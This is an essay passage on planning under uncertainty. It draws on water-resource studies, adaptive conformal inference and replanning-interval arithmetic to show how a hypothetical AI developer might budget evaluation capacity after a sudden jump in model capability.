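Even in a year when little changes, two careful teams could draw up different lists of scenarios. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of scenarios matters in a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. They compared 4,611 plans using 18,000 scenarios, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets covered the possible conditions evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and others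 ran from the best conditions to the worst.

Changing the type of scenario set typically altered a plan's robustness score by more than 10 per cent. The ranking of the plans hardly changed, except under a few unusual measures of robustness. The type of set also mattered more than its size, so adding more scenarios of the same type won't reveal much about how the scores depend on the type of set.

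That is encouraging for a developer that wants to choose a plan rather than put an exact figure on its safety. But every set of scenarios kept each uncertain quantity within the same limits, so the experiment tested changes within those limits, not changes beyond them. The plans also came from a search that optimised for a single reference scenario. McPhail and colleagues expect the detailed results to be specific to this case.

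A study of a real river basin was less reassuring. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (Quinn et al., 2020) examined drought risk for hundreds of water rights holders in the Upper Colorado. It repeated the analysis with four sets of scenarios: one based on historical records, one on climate projections, one on reconstructions of the distant past, and a broad sample covering all three. The ranking of users by robustness and the factors that seemed to matter most both differed between the sets.

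Planners use such an analysis to decide what to monitor, so a poor choice of scenarios could lead them to watch the wrong signposts. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't avoid this problem because, as Eos explains in its summary of the research, the analysis still relies on assumptions about how far each factor can vary and which factors vary together.

Scenario choice probably matters more when planners design a new plan than when they compare existing ones. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* searched for the best ways to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, and found important differences between designs optimised for different groups of climate scenarios. Similarly, adding the jump barely affected the invented developer's choice between the two best of its four plans, but raised its purchase under the regret rule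 from $12.3 million to $22.1 million. The developer could ask two people to draw up separate lists of futures and see whether the same plan wins on both.

Whether an adaptive plan does better than a fixed one can depend on which scenarios are included. McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier study of airport planning in which the fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide range. Someone who opposes flexibility can therefore make it look wasteful by leaving out the extreme scenarios.

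### When it pays to plan for learning

An adaptive plan relies on the planner learning something by waiting. *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* (Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek, 2019) estimated the value of that knowledge in advance for a proposed dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models consistently project that the region will get warmer, but they differ on whether it will get wetter or drier. The city could build a reservoir of 80 million cubic metres, one of 120 million, or a smaller one designed so that engineers could raise the dam later.

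The researchers made up many possible observations of future rainfall and temperature. For each one, they calculated how much more weight planners should give to the climate models that had predicted it. They used the updated weights to find the best decision in each 20-year period, and simulated 1,000 possible climates.

In the main case, the flexible dam was the best first choice in 90 per cent of the simulations, and in about 90 per cent of the cases where planners chose it, they never needed to enlarge it. In a separate comparison of three climates, without probabilities, the maximum regret was $77 million for the small dam, $19 million for the large one and $4 million for the flexible one.

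Flexibility was less valuable when extra capacity was cheap to build. The large dam had 50 per cent more capacity than the small one but cost only 30 per cent more, and when the researchers stopped discounting future costs, it became the best choice in 80 per cent of simulations. Desalination plants have weaker economies of scale, and the flexible design was the best choice for them more than 80 per cent of the time, even without discounting. Evaluation capacity is more like desalination, since a company can hire one more tester or rent one more chip without redesigning everything. *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties* (Fletcher, 2018) found that flexible planning reduced expected costs by 9 to 28 per cent across three applications, but its advantage over a fixed robust design varied considerably.

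These savings come from simulations, and nobody has observed them in a finished dam. Fletcher and colleagues also assumed that the set of climate models would stay the same. They acknowledge that a planner repeating the analysis in 40 years with newer models might revise the ranges by more than in the simulations. The equivalent assumption in AI is that planners are already considering every explanation of progress they will consider next year, and the July jump contradicts it.

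### Adjusting a range after every miss

Statisticians have developed methods that keep adjusting a forecaster's ranges without assuming that the future resembles the past. Ordinary *conformal inference* sets the width of a range from past errors. If 90 per cent of a forecaster's errors were below $2 million, the next 90 per cent range is the forecast plus or minus $2 million. This assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference, which is a poor assumption when the trend is changing.

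Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the stated percentage change after each outcome:

α_(*t*+1) = α_*t* + γ · (α − err_*t*)

Here α is the share of misses the forecaster is willing to accept, and α_*t* is the share used to set the range for forecast *t*. The error term err_*t* is 1 if the outcome fell outside that range and 0 if inside. The step size γ controls how strongly the forecaster reacts to each outcome.

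With a target miss rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers α_*t* by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. A developer that starts with a 90 per cent range would move to a 94.5 per cent range after one miss, and would then need nine hits in a row to return to 90 per cent. Three misses in a row from the start would push α_*t* below zero, and the range would become infinitely wide.

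Gibbs and Candès prove that over *T* forecasts, whatever process generates the data,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (*T* · γ)

where α₁ is the starting value. They tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. For some stocks, a version that never adjusted strayed far from the target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed about as close to 90 per cent as chance would allow.

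A stock market provides a new outcome every trading day, but the hypothetical developer tests only six models a year. With the developer's target and step size, the bound is 19/*T*.

| Forecasts | Time at six a year | Largest guaranteed gap between actual and target share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | 1.58 |
| 100 | 17 years | 0.19 |
| 2,880 | 480 years | 0.007 |

A bound of 1.58 on the gap guarantees nothing, because the share of misses can't differ from 10 per cent by more than 0.9. After 100 forecasts, the bound still allows up to 29 per cent of them to miss. The step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments would make the bound nearly ten times weaker. A step size of 0.5 would tighten it to 0.23 after 12 forecasts, but after a single miss the next seven ranges would be infinitely wide, so they would cover every outcome but be useless to the developer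 as forecasts.

The bound describes the worst case, so the method may do much better in practice. *SPLICE (2026)*, which applies the method to gaps in hourly data, calculates that with 2,184 forecasts the bound guarantees coverage only to within 4.6 percentage points of the target, but measured coverage was substantially closer. However, the guarantee applies to the average over many forecasts. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series (2026)* points out that the method doesn't guarantee validity at each step, whereas a developer about to sign a large contract cares most about the next range.

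Sudden shifts are also difficult. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift (2025)* reports simulations in which existing methods struggled to regain coverage after an abrupt change. The proposed method stayed close to its target, but the simulations measured this over windows of 250 observations, while the developer would have only one miss to learn from after the July jump.

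The developer can still use the method for things it observes often. Its six models make 2,880 test attempts a year, and it could forecast how many tokens each attempt will use. The last line of the table shows how tight the bound would be if the developer updated its range after every attempt. But it runs attempts in parallel, so many outcomes arrive only after it has made the next forecasts. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback (2026)* studies this kind of delay. A better forecast of tokens per attempt would improve the developer's weekly scheduling, but wouldn't show how long next year's tasks need to be.

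### How often to replan

Replanning takes staff time and may mean cancelling work, but an old plan becomes more expensive to keep as conditions change. Suppose each revision costs *c*, and the monthly loss from an outdated plan grows by *a* for every month since the last revision. The average monthly cost is lowest if the developer replans every

√(2*c*/*a*) months

If a revision costs the developer $100,000 and the monthly loss grows by $50,000 each month, it should replan every two months, which happens to be how often it tests a model. If conditions changed four times as fast, it should replan every month. These figures are invented. Different decisions also need different schedules, because the developer can reassign chips every week but can't change an order it has already placed.

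Constant revision also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Testers may have to abandon half-finished tasks, and colleagues stop taking a plan seriously if they expect it to change next week. Outsiders also can't easily judge a plan that keeps changing, as OpenAI's varying compute totals show. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to the training environments it was using for roughly a month so that it could rebuild the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. It might have found fewer problems if it had stopped to check sooner.

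The developer also has to tell real change from noise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimated time horizon to about double. If the developer's measurements are that uncertain and their errors are independent, the ratio between two successive readings can be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Ordinary growth at the middle rate makes the horizon 1.4 times as long between tests, so the new reading could be anywhere from half the old one to 3.8 times the old one even if nothing unusual has happened. The July jump would produce a reading about 5.7 times the old one. That justifies a new plan, once the developer has retested the previous model in the same way to check that the testing method hasn't changed.

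It is harder to tell whether a jump is a single event or the start of faster growth. In the invented developer's first half-year, the horizon rises about elevenfold, from 16 hours to 180. If the developer expected another elevenfold rise by December, it would budget $114 million, four times the actual need. If it dismissed the jump as an error, it would budget $7.1 million, a quarter of the need.

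One more test wouldn't show whether growth had returned to normal or the faster pace had continued. The horizon would rise 1.4-fold in the first case and 2.2-fold in the second, and the measurement error is larger than that difference. After three tests, the increases would be 2.8-fold and 11-fold, far enough apart to distinguish, but six months would have passed.

In the meantime, the developer can do things that make sense either way, such as borrowing chips, running the most important tests first and exercising its options, but it should put off signing a three-year contract. Choosing the step size in adaptive conformal inference involves a similar choice. According to Gibbs and Candès, a larger step adapts faster to real shifts but makes the ranges less stable. They show that the ideal step grows with the size of the shifts, but a planner learns that size only afterwards.

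### The case against planning this way

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that these methods belong in slower-moving fields, because AI changes faster than a developer can collect enough outcomes to check its ranges. Planners can also call every failure a "break" or a "new variable", so that no failure ever counts against the method.

The most serious objection is that plans for AI alter the trend they respond to. Building flood walls in London doesn't make the sea rise, but an AI developer uses the compute it orders to train the model it then has to pay to evaluate. If a larger order shortened the doubling time from 122 days to 89, the evaluation bill would rise from $7.1 million to $15.3 million. A developer that bought chips because it expected fast progress would help to cause that progress, and its rivals might buy more chips in response. The probabilities of fast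 and slow growth therefore depend partly on the decision they are supposed to inform.

The best defense of the methods is that the developer has to order some capacity, so they need only do better than the alternatives. A developer that relied on its middle forecast would have bought $7.1 million of capacity, and its regret after the jump would have been $64 million, compared with $40 million under the option plan. Buying $15.3 million on a bolder forecast would have done as well as the option plan, but it would have bankrupted the company if growth had been slow.

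Analysts can also model the plan's effect on the trend. In robust decision making, this effect is one more relationship in the model, so the developer can test each compute order together with the evaluation costs it would create. This would at least stop the company from approving the compute and evaluation budgets separately. Rivals' responses are harder to model.

The shortage of data weakens the case for precise ranges more than the case for the preparations that come out of the analysis. Shorter lead times, ranked tests and an agreed right to delay a release don't depend on an accurate growth rate. A sensible manager could have thought of some of these without the mathematics, but the calculations show how much each is worth, and a manager who wants to keep chips in reserve will need figures to persuade the sales department.

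The sceptic is right that there must be some way to tell when a method has failed. The developer could record each costly surprise and note whether it fell inside the range, fell outside it, or came from something nobody had listed. If outcomes keep falling just above the range, the ranges are too narrow and the developer can widen them. If most of the losses come from things nobody had listed, it should spend less on forecasting and keep more staff and chips unassigned.
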